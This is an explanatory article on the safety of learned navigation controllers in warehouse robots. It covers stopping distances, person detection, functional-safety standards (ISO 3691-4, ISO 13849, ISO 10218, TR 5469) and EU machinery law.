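# Safety of learned controllers in mobile robot navigation under uncertain sensing

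## How a mobile robot navigates and where learning enters

A mobile robot moves itself from place to place to do a job, which in warehouses and factories is mostly carrying carts, pallets and boxes of parts. The oldest industrial type, the automated guided vehicle (AGV), dates from the 1950s and follows a fixed path. *Automated Guided Vehicles (AGVs) and Autonomous Mobile Robots (AMRs)*, a guide by the British robot association Automate UK, lists floor lines or wires, radio beacons, camera systems and lasers as ways to keep an AGV on its path. An autonomous mobile robot (AMR) has a map and a destination and works out the route itself. People in the trade often use the two names interchangeably, even though the two types pose different safety problems.

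An AGV on a known line can go wrong in only a few ways. The American standard for such vehicles, B56.5, first appeared in 1978 and, according to The Robot Report, initially focused on making the vehicle stop if it left its path or met an obstacle. An AMR drives around the obstacle, so nobody has checked in advance every path it will take. In a typical case from the International Federation of Robotics' *New U.S. Standard Sets the Bar for Industrial Mobile Robot Safety*, a robot in a Swiss factory re-routes itself around an unexpected stack of pallets, stops when an employee approaches, and starts again when the employee walks away.

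For example, a wheeled AMR that moves carts in a warehouse might be driving down an aisle at 1.5 m/s, a brisk walking pace, towards a crossing with another aisle. Tall racks line both aisles up to the corner, and the right-hand one could hide a worker walking towards the same crossing. The robot must choose a speed and a direction several times a second.

### From sensor reading to wheel command

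Most navigation software works in stages. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) describes the common arrangement as a hierarchy with perception at the top, followed by a global planner, a local planner and a feedback controller.

Perception begins with localisation, which is estimating the robot's position and heading. The software combines the count of wheel turns with a laser scan of the racks and matches both against the stored map. It might estimate that the robot is four metres short of the crossing and slightly left of centre. Carefully designed software keeps a probability distribution over possible positions, called a belief, instead of a single best guess.

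The robot next builds a local map, usually an occupancy grid, which divides the floor into cells and marks each one free or occupied. From the grid the software can compute a signed-distance function, which gives the distance from any point to the nearest obstacle surface. The value is positive outside the obstacle, zero on its surface and negative inside. The robot has no measurements of the floor behind the right-hand rack, since no laser beam has reached it. Designers have to choose whether to treat such unseen cells as free, occupied or a separate category, and this choice matters a great deal at a blind corner.

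Detection distinguishes a worker from a pallet, which a grid does not do. It picks out objects in camera images or laser scans and estimates where each is and how fast it is moving. Prediction then estimates how those objects will move over the next few seconds. The simplest method assumes that everyone keeps their current velocity. Others simulate how pedestrians keep their distance from one another, or use a trained network that produces several possible paths with a probability for each. A planner can also skip behavioural prediction and guard against the worst motion that a person could physically make. This needs fewer assumptions, but as Derajić notes, it can leave the planner with no admissible path in dense crowds, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

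Meanwhile, the global planner has searched a coarse map for a route to the loading dock, typically with a shortest-path algorithm such as A*. The route is purely geometric, so it runs straight through the crossing without specifying how fast the robot should travel there.

The local planner sets the robot's speed. One classical method, the dynamic window approach, considers only the velocities that the motors and brakes can reach within the next control interval. It simulates a short arc for each velocity, discards those that end in a collision or leave too little room to stop, and scores the rest on progress, clearance and speed. Model predictive control, a more recent alternative, optimises a short trajectory, applies only its first command, and repeats the calculation from the next measurement.

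The result is a forward speed *v* and a turning rate *ω*. For a robot with two driven wheels a distance *b* apart, the controller converts these into a left wheel speed of *v* − *ωb*/2 and a right wheel speed of *v* + *ωb*/2, then corrects for slip and lag as the wheels turn. Many industrial robots also have a separate safety layer of certified sensors and logic that slows or stops the machine regardless of the navigation software's commands.

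Errors can pass down this chain undetected. Suppose the worker steps out and the detector marks the spot as free floor, an error called a misdetection. The predictor then doesn't predict the worker's motion, the local planner treats the crossing as open, and the controller accurately follows the plan into the worker. Errors also feed back, because each command changes what the sensors record next. Once a detector's own outputs steer the robot, its input images may therefore differ from the recorded drives it was tested on, an effect called closed-loop distribution shift.

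### Where learned components sit today

A learned component is a part of the software whose behaviour comes from training on data. It can be used at any of these stages, and the consequences of its mistakes depend on which one. Derajić notes that an inaccurate cost function may only make the robot inefficient, whereas an inaccurate prediction or safety constraint can make a dangerous motion look feasible.

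Learning is most established in perception. A supplier's case study, Texas Instruments' *Amazon Robotics and TI*, lists machine learning and object recognition among the technologies in Amazon's mobile robots. Learning may also be moving into path planning. Nebula's *Amazon patents robot coordination using machine learning* describes a granted patent in which warehouse robots plan their own paths with a model trained on simulated scenarios. The patent shows that Amazon wanted to protect the idea, but not that its robots use it in working warehouses.

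Researchers have also trained networks that cover most of the chain at once. *CanonNav* (2026) describes systems such as GNM and ViNT, which learned by imitating demonstrations collected on many different robots, and later systems that generate several candidate trajectories from the camera view. These are learned controllers, meaning learned components that choose the robot's motion, directly or through a planner. *Less Is More* (2026) describes one that runs on a computer aboard a four-legged robot. Its network turns camera images into waypoints six times a second, and a simple path follower steers towards them. With only a forward-facing camera, the robot collided with obstacles because they vanished from its input as soon as they left the field of view. Adding cameras on the left and right fixed this. A conventional system with an occupancy grid would have kept those obstacles on the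 map.

The most fully learned systems are vision-language-action models, large networks that take images, the robot's own motion data and a written instruction, and produce motor commands. Salimpour and Hazara (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Foundation Models Generalize to Mobile Robot Navigation?*, fine-tuned several of them, most originally built for robot arms, to produce forward speed and turning rate directly. The models handled a new scene or camera view fairly well, but did worse when the target object was unfamiliar or when familiar commands came in a new order. Such a system has no map or separate planner between the image and the motor commands, so an engineer has no intermediate result to inspect.

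Industry is more cautious than this research, at least where robots drive among people. Davey reported for Reuters in June 2026 that Amazon's current Proteus robot works only in the dock areas of 25 US sites, moving carts of up to nearly 400 kg. Its successor is meant to operate across whole warehouse floors and work out its own tasks and routes, and is due to be deployed in Europe in the first half of 2027. Amazon says employees will direct it in plain language. Inbound Logistics' *Warehouse Robots At Your Service* (2026) reported that the new version was still in pilot trials in Amazon's laboratories that July. None of this implies that a neural network sets the wheel speeds, since a language model can pick the destination while a conventional planner controls the driving.

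Vision-language-action models are also used in live warehouses to pick goods. Constantin (2026), in *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots*, reports the company's claim that its model halved the number of human interventions caused by the robots. However, a dropped parcel is a much less serious mistake than a 400 kg cart in the wrong aisle.

### What the robot cannot be sure of

Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, trace uncertainty in robot control to imperfect models of the robot's dynamics, noisy measurements, poorly characterised surroundings, and other agents whose plans are unknown. Like much of control theory, they leave out perception and state estimation, which account for a good part of the difficulty at a blind crossing. It also helps to group the sources of uncertainty by what would reduce them.

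Sensor noise is the mildest form of sensing uncertainty. A laser reading may be off by a few centimetres, but the errors average out over repeated readings, and a designer who has a firm bound on the error can add it to the required clearance. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) took essentially this approach in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proving that a broad class of obstacle-avoidance controllers stays safe when the position error has a known limit.

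A robot can resolve occlusion only by changing its viewpoint or getting information from elsewhere, such as a camera mounted above the crossing. More scans from the same spot will not show the floor behind the rack, so the robot can be wrong about whether the crossing is safe even if it perceives everything in view with perfect accuracy.

Inputs that are rare in the detector's training data cause a different kind of error. For example, the worker may be kneeling in full view or half covered by a large carton. The network still returns an answer, possibly with high confidence, and the answer may not show that the input was unusual.

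Even with perfect perception, a robot cannot observe what people intend to do. A worker standing at the corner may wait for the robot, or step out while looking at a phone. A designer can, however, bound the possible movements. Mitsch and colleagues allow people and vehicles to move in any way below a known top speed. Such a bound makes the robot cautious around everyone, including the many workers who would have waited.

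The hardest uncertainty to deal with is error in the model itself, since every estimate above relies on it. For example, the planner may assume that the robot can brake at 1 m/s² when a heavy cart and a dusty floor allow half that. Brunke and colleagues write the robot's dynamics as a nominal part, based on prior knowledge, plus an unknown part to be learned from data. If the unknown part is large and nobody has measured it, the robot's uncertainty estimates will be too small. Mitsch and colleagues point out that formal verification covers every possible run of the model but cannot establish that the model is realistic, so they pair their proofs with monitors that compare the model with reality while the robot drives.

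### Why a clear gap is not yet safety

The distance that a robot needs in order to stop has two parts. During the reaction time *t* it continues at its full speed *v*. Then it brakes at a constant deceleration *a*, which takes a further *v*²/(2*a*). Together:

*d* = *v·t* + *v*²/(2*a*)

*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), a study of fixed robot installations, divides reaction time into the scanner's response time, the industrial controller's cycle time and the time the brakes take to engage. The same arithmetic applies to a mobile robot. If the warehouse robot has a reaction time of 0.3 s and brakes at 1 m/s², then at 1.5 m/s it travels 0.45 m before it starts to slow and 1.125 m while braking, about 1.6 m in all.

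If a pallet is 1.2 m ahead, the robot will hit it, even though the map is correct and a collision check finds no overlap between them. After the reaction time, the robot has 0.75 m left to brake and reaches the pallet at almost 0.9 m/s. A robot can sometimes swerve, but there is little room for that between two racks. Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state, meaning that the robot has not yet hit anything but no manoeuvre can prevent a collision. The safe set consists of the states from which the robot can still avoid harm, given its dynamics and brakes. It is smaller than the set of collision-free states, and it shrinks as speed rises.

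Small changes in the inputs move the result a long way:

| Speed | Reaction time | Braking | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 m/s | 0.3 s | 1 m/s² | 0.5 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.3 s | 1 m/s² | 1.6 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.5 s | 1 m/s² | 1.9 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.3 s | 0.5 m/s² | 2.7 m |
| 3 m/s | 0.3 s | 1 m/s² | 5.4 m |

The third row shows the possible effect of a slower perception network. The fourth row is for the heavy cart on the dusty floor, where a planner still using the 1.6 m figure would be more than a metre short.

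People, unlike pallets, can move while the robot is stopping. The robot needs 0.3 s to react and 1.5 s to brake, a total of 1.8 s. *Data-Driven Configuration* uses a worst-case walking speed of 1.6 m/s from ISO 13855, at which a worker covers 2.9 m before the robot stops. If the two are heading straight at each other, the robot must begin to react when they are about 4.5 m apart, plus an allowance for measurement error. At the crossing, a worker who is out of sight and nearly three metres from the corner can be in the robot's path by the time it stops.

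So the robot has to slow down for somebody it has not seen and who may not exist. The formula can be turned around to give the highest speed from which the robot can stop within a visible distance *d*:

*v* = √(*a*²*t*² + 2*ad*) − *at*

If the rack hides the worker until the robot is only half a metre from the worker's path, the robot should reach the corner at no more than about 0.74 m/s, half its cruising speed. Slowing down this much at every corner reduces throughput. Widening the zone in which a person's presence triggers a stop also reduces throughput, because people enter a larger zone more often and the robot must stop and restart each time. A smaller zone permits the same speed only with harsher braking. Learned perception and prediction are appealing largely because a robot with good evidence that the side aisle is empty could keep its speed. If that evidence is wrong, however,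 the robot may be moving too fast to stop before it reaches the worker's path.

### Why study learned-controller safety in this setting

Researchers worried about such accidents before the current generation of models. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour arising from the poor design of real-world AI systems, and argued for studying them through practical problems in machine learning rather than extreme scenarios. To show what can happen when the conditions of use differ from those of training, they described a fictional cleaning robot whose strategies, learned in an office, might be dangerous on a factory floor. They were especially concerned about bad decisions that are silent and unpredictable. The misdetected worker at the crossing is an example of such a decision, in a kind of machine that companies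 now sell.

Warehouse navigation suits safety research because its failures are physical, which makes them much easier to count than, for example, harm from bad written advice. A collision has a time, a place and an impact speed, and investigators can usually agree on whether it happened. Researchers can compare controllers by counting contacts per run or human interventions per shift.

Engineers can often use stopping as a simple fallback when a learned controller cannot be trusted, because a wheeled robot on a level floor, unlike an aircraft, can halt and stay halted. They can also prove safety properties that rely on stopping. Mitsch and colleagues call a robot passively safe if it is standing still during any collision with a moving person or vehicle. Such a robot may still stop directly in front of a forklift that has no room left to brake, so Mitsch and colleagues also define passive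 friendly safety, which requires the robot to leave others enough space to avoid the collision themselves.

Rules for certifying mobile robots already exist, so researchers can measure a learned controller against requirements they did not write. According to IFR, the American standard R15.08 covers ground robots that can plan their own routes and re-plan them when an obstacle appears. It applies to industrial and commercial sites where public access is restricted and the people who may meet the robot can be trained in its safe use.

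## What safety rules demand and how industry meets them

The rules for a warehouse robot come from machinery safety, a field much older than machine learning. Its central concept is functional safety, the part of a machine's safety that depends on protective control equipment working correctly. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report usually cited as TR 5469, describes three steps for reducing risk. Engineers first remove or reduce the hazard through design, for example by making the robot lighter or slower. They then add guards and protective devices, the step that includes functional safety, and finally give users warnings and instructions.

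### From a hazard to a performance level

The work starts with a risk assessment. Belzile, Wanang-Siyapdjie and colleagues (2025), in *From Safety Standards to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic Systems Deployment*, rate each hazard by four factors: the severity of the possible injury, people's exposure to the hazard, the probability of the event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. They studied construction sites, but the same factors apply at an aisle crossing. A 400 kg cart can injure a worker seriously, workers pass the crossing all day, and they have little time to get out of the way because of the rack. If the assessors find the risk intolerable, they add a protective measure and assess again, because the measure may create a new hazard.

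That measure is often a safety function, an action the control equipment takes to bring the machine to a safe state, or keep it there, when a specific hazard arises. To build one that stops the robot before it touches a person, an engineer needs numerical limits. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Based Mobile* (2026), a hazard analysis of an AI-based mobile robot, requires the robot to stay further from any person than its braking distance. It also limits speed to 1.0 m/s within two metres of a person and 0.5 m/s within one metre. With a reaction time of 0.3 s and braking at 1 m/s², the warehouse robot stops from 1.0 m/s in 0.8 m. That is more than enough if a person two metres away is standing still, but if the person is walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, it will still be moving at about 0.5 m/s when they meet.

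The assessors also decide how reliable the function must be. ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related parts of control systems, has five performance levels (PL), from a to e, with e the most demanding. Each level corresponds to a range for the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour (PFHD). For PL d, the range is one in ten million to one in a million. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the function unable to act when needed, so a scanner fault that stops the robot is a safe failure.

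One million hours is about 114 years of continuous running for one robot, but a fleet of a thousand robots that each run 5,000 hours a year accumulates five million hours annually. At PL d, the operator of that fleet should expect between 0.5 and 5 dangerous failures a year. Most of these would hurt nobody, because a person would also have to be in the robot's way before the fault was detected.

Engineers calculate the rate of dangerous failures from the system's parts. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lists the inputs: the mean time until each channel fails dangerously, the share of dangerous failures that the system detects, its resistance to faults that disable both channels at once, and its category, which describes its redundancy. In Category 3, for example, no single fault may disable the function. Engineers then add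 the rates along the chain. In a Siemens emergency-stop design that the paper uses for reference, detection contributes about 0.9 dangerous failures per billion hours, and the safety controller with its input and output modules contributes another 5. Both figures are good enough for PL e.

### What the standards require for detecting people

ISO 3691-4 is the international standard for driverless industrial trucks. The current edition, ISO's *Industrial trucks — Safety requirements and verification — Part 4* (2023), explicitly covers autonomous mobile robots. A draft revision, ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2026), does not cover the additional hazards of trucks meant for public zones, so a robot in a shop or hospital corridor needs other rules as well.

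According to TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021), a certifier's guide to the first edition, the standard sets minimum performance levels (PLs) for 27 safety functions. Person detection and brake control both need PL d, while parking brake control needs only PL b. The older European standard, EN 1525, required only that the detector generate a signal enabling the brakes to stop the truck. ISO 3691-4 requires the truck to stop before its rigid parts or load touch a stationary person, so the manufacturer has to assess the detector and brakes together. With more than half a metre of clearance on both sides and ahead, the truck may travel at its rated speed if detection is active, but at no more than 0.3 m/s if detection is muted. According to Pilz's *Updated edition of ISO 3691-4 published* (2023), the later edition also sets performance levels for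 detecting people and for braking.

The requirement covers only stationary people. TÜV Rheinland lists people who approach the truck or step sideways into its path as outside the standard's scope. A robot can therefore fully meet the requirement and still hit a worker who walks out from behind a rack at a blind corner.

ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robot arms, treats moving people differently. One of its methods for letting people and robots share a space is speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot slows as a person comes closer so that it can always stop before contact. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give the usual formula for the highest permitted speed:

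*v* = √(*v*ₕ² + *a*²*t*² + 2*a*(*d* − *C*)) − *at* − *v*ₕ

Here *v*ₕ is the person's walking speed towards the robot, *d* the current distance, *C* the smallest separation that the designer allows, *t* the reaction time and *a* the braking deceleration. If the person stands still and *C* is zero, the formula reduces to the one for stopping within a visible distance. For the warehouse robot, again with *C* at zero, the two cases come out as follows:

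| Distance to the person | Highest speed, person standing | Highest speed, person approaching at 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.74 m/s | almost zero |
| 1 m | 1.15 m/s | 0.26 m/s |
| 2 m | 1.72 m/s | 0.68 m/s |
| 3 m | 2.17 m/s | 1.04 m/s |
| 4.5 m | 2.71 m/s | 1.51 m/s |

To protect walking people, a designer has to accept well under half the speed at two metres. The limits in *Runtime Safety Engineering* fall between the values in the two columns.

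The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 also changed how the standard assigns performance levels. *More safety for humans and machines*, by the scanner manufacturer SICK, explains that the old edition often had a blanket requirement for PL d, whereas the new one sets a level for each safety function according to its risk. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* counts more than 20 required functions, up from just a few in 2011. IBF Solutions describes a new class of very weak robots for which PL b usually suffices. Category 3 redundancy is also no longer mandatory if the calculated failure rate is low enough, as KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* discusses, but none of these changes makes detection easier for a 400 kg cart.

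The American standard, R15.08, has separate parts for manufacturers, the integrators who install a robot system, and users. In *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (EHS Today, July 2026), Michael Bearman stresses that Part 2 extends duties to warehouses, which must have a site-specific risk assessment before installation. Belzile and colleagues describe Part 2 as addressed to integrators. The assessment is the natural place to deal with the blind crossing, whoever carries it out, because the manufacturer cannot know where a customer will put the racks.

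### How the safety layer stops the robot

Manufacturers usually meet the detection requirement with safety-rated laser scanners. A scanner sends pulses of light through a horizontal plane, typically at about shin height, and measures how long each takes to return. An engineer programs the scanner with one or more protective fields, which are areas of floor in front of the robot. If anything appears inside the active field, the scanner switches off its output signal, and a safety controller applies the brakes and cuts drive power. A broken cable also interrupts the signal, which stops the robot.

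The field has to grow with speed. At 1.5 m/s the warehouse robot needs a field at least 1.6 m long ahead of it, plus an allowance for measurement error, and at 0.75 m/s it needs only 0.5 m. Safety-rated wheel encoders measure the speed, and the safety controller selects the matching field. It doesn't take the speed from the navigation software, because a wrong value could leave the robot with a field too short to stop in. Many robots also have a larger warning field that makes them slow down early and avoid a hard stop.

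The navigation software can choose any route within these limits, but it cannot cancel a stop. If a misdetection leads the planner to accelerate towards a worker, the scanner still stops the robot, because it needs only a strong enough reflection from a leg and does not have to identify the object as a person. A company can therefore put an experimental planner on a certified vehicle without certifying the planner.

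But the scanner cannot see through the rack. If the worker steps out half a metre ahead while the robot is travelling at 1.5 m/s, the robot will hit the worker when it has barely begun to brake, even if every part of the safety layer is working. Something else, such as a speed zone on the map, a mirror-mounted or overhead sensor, or a cautious planner, has to slow the robot before the corner. If people's safety depends on that measure, engineers have to treat it as a safety function too.

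A single scanning plane has other blind spots. A load that juts out from a shelf at chest height passes above it, as does a tabletop whose legs stand to either side of the robot's path. At the edge of a loading dock the beam hits nothing, so the scanner gets the same reading as it would over clear floor. Clean glass lets most of the light through, so the scanner may miss it. Manufacturers can add downward-facing sensors, cameras or pressure-sensitive bumpers, but each has blind spots of its own and must meet a performance level if people rely on it for safety.

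Some hazards cannot be recognized by shape. In GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, the roboticist George Pappas notes that pouring hot water into a mug is fine, but pouring it onto someone's hand is dangerous. Similarly, a warehouse scanner cannot distinguish a carton of towels from a carton of solvent.

The protection also slows robots down. Parma and colleagues simulated a robot arm for 15,000 seconds near a person whose movements they had recorded. Under the standard speed and separation formula, the arm moved at an average of 15% of its planned pace and completed 41 laps of its task. With a control barrier function that also used the person's acceleration, it completed 994 laps but strayed badly from its intended path. A mobile robot that meets people only occasionally would lose much less time.

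### When nothing has broken

The hourly rates above apply to components that break. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024) explains that standards set a maximum probability of failure for random faults, such as a burnt-out transistor, and address systematic errors by requiring developers to follow certain methods. ISO/IEC define a systematic failure as one with a fixed cause that only a change to the design, manufacture, procedures or documentation can remove. The usual example is a software bug, which doesn't appear or disappear through wear and causes a failure every time its triggering conditions occur.

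A detector that misses a kneeling worker fails in the same way as software with a bug. The processor and memory work correctly, every self-test passes, and the network computes exactly what its trained weights specify, but the output is wrong. An engineer could calculate a PFHD for the computer that runs the detector and find that it satisfies PL d, but the PFHD would not measure how often the detector misses people.

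Redundancy helps very little here. Two processors running the same network on the same image will miss the same worker, so comparing their outputs won't reveal the error. Two different networks may also miss the same worker if they learned from similar data. Pairing a scanner with a camera is better, since a dark trouser leg that the scanner misses and an unusual posture that the camera's network misses are unlikely to coincide, but someone still has to check that.

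If a detector overlooks one person in a thousand for long enough to matter, and the robot meets ten people an hour, it will have a dangerous miss every hundred hours on average. That is ten thousand times the upper limit for PL d. To meet the limit, the detector could miss only one person in ten million, a rate that would take an enormous number of test hours to demonstrate. The comparison is rough because ISO 13849-1 does not apply its hourly limit to misses of this kind. These misses can cause collisions just as the failures covered by the limit can, so the certified figure leaves out part of the risk to workers.

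Developers of conventional software control systematic errors by writing a precise specification, reviewing the code against it and testing each requirement. ISO/IEC point out that the behavior of a machine-learning system depends less on the specification and more on the training data. Nobody can specify in terms of pixels what makes an image contain a person, so reviewers have no complete requirement to check the weights against. ISO 21448, a separate standard for road vehicles, covers harm caused by performance limits in a system that otherwise works as designed.

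### Where ISO/IEC place AI in a safety system

TR 5469 sorts uses of AI in two ways, the first being how closely the AI is involved in the safety function. The examples in this table apply these levels of involvement to the warehouse robot.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make decisions automatically | A network decides whether a person is near enough to require a stop |
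| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automated decisions | A network looks for signs that the scanner is deteriorating |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make decisions automatically | A tool generates the stopping logic, which then runs as ordinary code |
| B2 | Used only in development, without automated decisions | A tool suggests test cases to an engineer |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A learned planner drives quickly towards people, so the scanner has to stop the robot more often |
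| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A stock-forecasting model runs on an isolated computer |

Most learned controllers with a separate safety layer belong at level C. ISO/IEC's example is a technique that changes how often the safety system has to act. A scanner that fails once in a million hours is a good last defence if the planner needs it twice a year, but a weaker one if the planner needs it every few minutes, because a fault then has far less time to be detected before someone is in danger.

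The other way to sort AI is by technology class, which depends on how well existing methods can establish that the AI has the properties a safety function needs. Class I covers AI that developers can build and review under existing functional safety standards, such as a small model whose behaviour they can fully analyse. Class II covers AI for which those standards alone are not enough, but developers can identify further methods that would establish the required properties. Class III covers AI for which nobody can yet identify such methods. Deep networks that recognise people are at best Class II, and whether a given network qualifies depends largely on how narrowly its designers have limited the conditions of use.

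ISO/IEC TR 5469 gives guidance but sets no requirements that a certifier could enforce. In it, ISO and IEC acknowledge that mature functional safety standards do not address AI and that some forbid it. The testing company Nemko adds, in *ISO/IEC TR 5469*, that the report has no numerical scale linking AI performance to the established integrity levels. An earlier report on machinery, ISO/TR 22100-5, does not fill this gap. According to BSI's *Safety of machinery — Relationship with ISO 12100*, it discusses machine learning in machines but excludes AI in safety sensors and other safety-related controls.

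Its intended successor, the technical specification TS 22440, will contain requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, DIN began work on Part 1 in February 2025. The page covers AI inside safety functions, conventional protection around AI, and AI as a development tool. Part 3 will give examples. The voting and comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to the listing for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. A committee draft is a middle stage of the process, so a robot maker cannot yet certify a learned person detector against the specification.

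### Whether AI belongs in the safety function

In EHS Today's *Michael Bearman*, Bearman supports using AI for navigation and routing but argues that a learned system should never control stopping. Bearman wants stopping to rely on logic that engineers can define and verify, because nobody fully understands how a learned system will behave in rare situations. Bearman argues that a chatbot that invents a fact is a nuisance, but an equivalent mistake in a warehouse involves a 3,000-pound vehicle among workers. As chief legal and safety officer of Vecna Robotics, which sells autonomous mobile robots, Bearman has both practical experience and a commercial interest.

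The position is persuasive for stopping at a detectable obstacle. An engineer can test whether a scanner responds to a dark cylinder at a given distance and expect the same result when the test is repeated. But Bearman also describes an accident that a distance-based safety layer would not have prevented. In 2018 a robot at a New Jersey fulfilment centre punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. Bearman's remedy is a site-specific risk assessment, which would have worked only if the assessors had thought of aerosol cans. A system that could recognise hazardous goods might also have helped.

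In *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put AI inside the safety function. They argue that conventional sensors are "semantically blind" and cannot, for example, tell an authorised operator from an intruder. In their prototype, a camera network finds people, software converts their positions into distances, and the robot stops if anyone is too close. At the design stage, a large language model helps turn the text of ISO 13849-1 into a rule, which engineers check. The model takes no part in decisions while the robot runs. Two identical computer boards work in parallel so that one can protect people while the other restarts. Huang and colleagues describe the result as a practical path towards Category 3 and PL d, which is a weaker claim than certification.

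Their design handles a crashed board or a late answer well. It offers less protection when the network fails to detect a person, because the stopping rule needs a distance to that person. The rule requires a separation of at least the maximum relative speed times the signal delay, plus 1.5 times the braking distance. For the warehouse robot and a worker walking towards it, this gives about 2.6 m, well short of the 4.5 m calculated earlier, because the rule leaves out the distance the worker walks while the robot brakes. The difference would be small for the robot arm in their demonstration, which stops quickly. A rule that suits one machine can therefore be unsafe on another, even when the code executes it correctly.

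One compromise is to let the learned detector request a stop or a lower speed, but never cancel a stop triggered by the scanner. The robot then gains some protection against overhanging loads and hazardous goods, and a missed detection leaves people no worse off than before, provided that nobody has relaxed the scanner's fields in return. ISO/IEC include such extra risk reduction in level C. But this arrangement can't let the robot drive faster, and the dispute is about that case, which is also the commercially valuable one. To drive at 1.5 m/s past a corner because a network reports that the side aisle is empty, the robot has to rely on the network for safety, which makes the network part of the safety function.

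Kindermann heads functional safety at the sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs and takes part in the work on TS 22440. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, Kindermann (2025) writes that an engineer who used AI in a safety function today would have to explain why, but that one day an engineer may have to explain an accident that AI would have prevented. Kindermann reports that some people say that day will never come, while others say it has already passed, perhaps in applications with simpler inputs than a self-driving car's. The case for waiting is stronger for a network that recognises people from camera images in a busy warehouse, because developers have neither an agreed standard nor an agreed way to show that the miss rate is low enough.

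### Robots that fall when the power goes off

Everything so far assumes that a robot without power is harmless. This is nearly always true of a wheeled robot on a level floor, because its brakes engage when the current stops. But Ding and colleagues at Siemens studied a walking humanoid that falls when its power is cut, possibly onto the person whose presence triggered the stop. They call this the fail-passive gap.

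Ding and colleagues set up a Unitree G1 humanoid to pick and place small cubes in a partly enclosed space of 3 m by 1.5 m, with a light curtain guarding the open side. When a person broke the beam, a certified safety controller sent a stop command over a wireless safety protocol, and software on the robot signaled the balancing controller to halt the robot and keep it standing. Established methods could cover the stop function up to the point where the command left the safety controller. After that, the stop depended on a computer that is not safety-rated and on a balancing policy with no known rate of dangerous failure, so they did not claim a performance level for the complete function.

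The ordinary emergency stop in Ding and colleagues' reference design uses two contactors, heavy-duty switches that disconnect the motors. Engineers have decades of data on how contactors fail. Under the standards, a Stop Category 0 removes power immediately, while a Stop Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then removes power. Ding and colleagues tentatively liken the humanoid's response to Category 1, but they did not know enough about the robot's internal behaviour to classify it firmly.

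This weakens the rule that AI must stay out of the safety function, at least for legged machines. If a learned policy keeps the robot upright, that policy has to work during an emergency stop. Bearman also warns that a humanoid of up to 150 pounds will fall wherever its battery runs out. Until someone can certify the balancing controller, the practical answer is a fence or light curtain far enough away that a falling robot cannot reach anyone. A warehouse that wants robots to work among its staff has good reason to keep using wheeled robots for now.

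### What European law requires

The European Union's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive, according to EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*. An earlier European Parliament summary gives the date as 14 January. Manufacturers must meet essential health and safety requirements before they can sell a machine, and harmonised standards supply most of the technical detail. The regulation aims to cover autonomous mobile machinery and AI modules that use learning techniques to perform safety functions.

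For most machines, the manufacturer can carry out the conformity assessment alone. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023) lists six categories that require an outside assessor. Two of them cover safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", one for components sold separately and the other for systems built into a machine. A learned planner on a robot with a conventional safety layer would normally not need outside assessment, because it performs no safety function, but a learned person detector that triggers the stop might need it.

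Whether it does depends on the meaning of "self-evolving", which the regulation does not define. Read literally, the term suggests a system that keeps learning after delivery, which very few safety products do. Intertek (2025) favours a wider reading that includes networks whose weights are frozen after training, because their behaviour was learned. Intertek sells testing and certification and would gain work from that reading, but there is a fair argument for it, since the kneeling worker is in equal danger from a frozen network and one that is still learning. A manufacturer who wants certainty before January 2027 would be wise to plan for an outside assessment.

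The EU's AI Act would have added duties for AI that performs safety functions in machinery, including rules on training data, cybersecurity and quality management. In 2026 lawmakers passed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, to remove machinery from the part of the Act that imposes these high-risk duties directly. The stated reason was to spare manufacturers from satisfying two overlapping laws. The European Commission had promoted the package as simpler and friendlier to innovation. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records the final vote in June, with 423 in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions, and lists "No overlapping rules for machinery product safety" among the results. The Commission has until August 2028 to add AI-specific safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, which can add detail without reopening the whole law.

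Trade unions object to the interval. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, written for the European Trade Union Confederation, Ståhl and Romani (2026) give the example of a forklift whose AI should brake for pedestrians but does not detect a colleague walking out from behind some boxes. Only the driver's braking prevents a collision, and no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI caused the failure. Ståhl and Romani argue that the AI Act already had ways to prevent duplication, and that lawmakers have replaced clear duties with ones that nobody has written yet. Manufacturers may use standards developed under the AI Act in the meantime, but standards cannot add protections that the law lacks.

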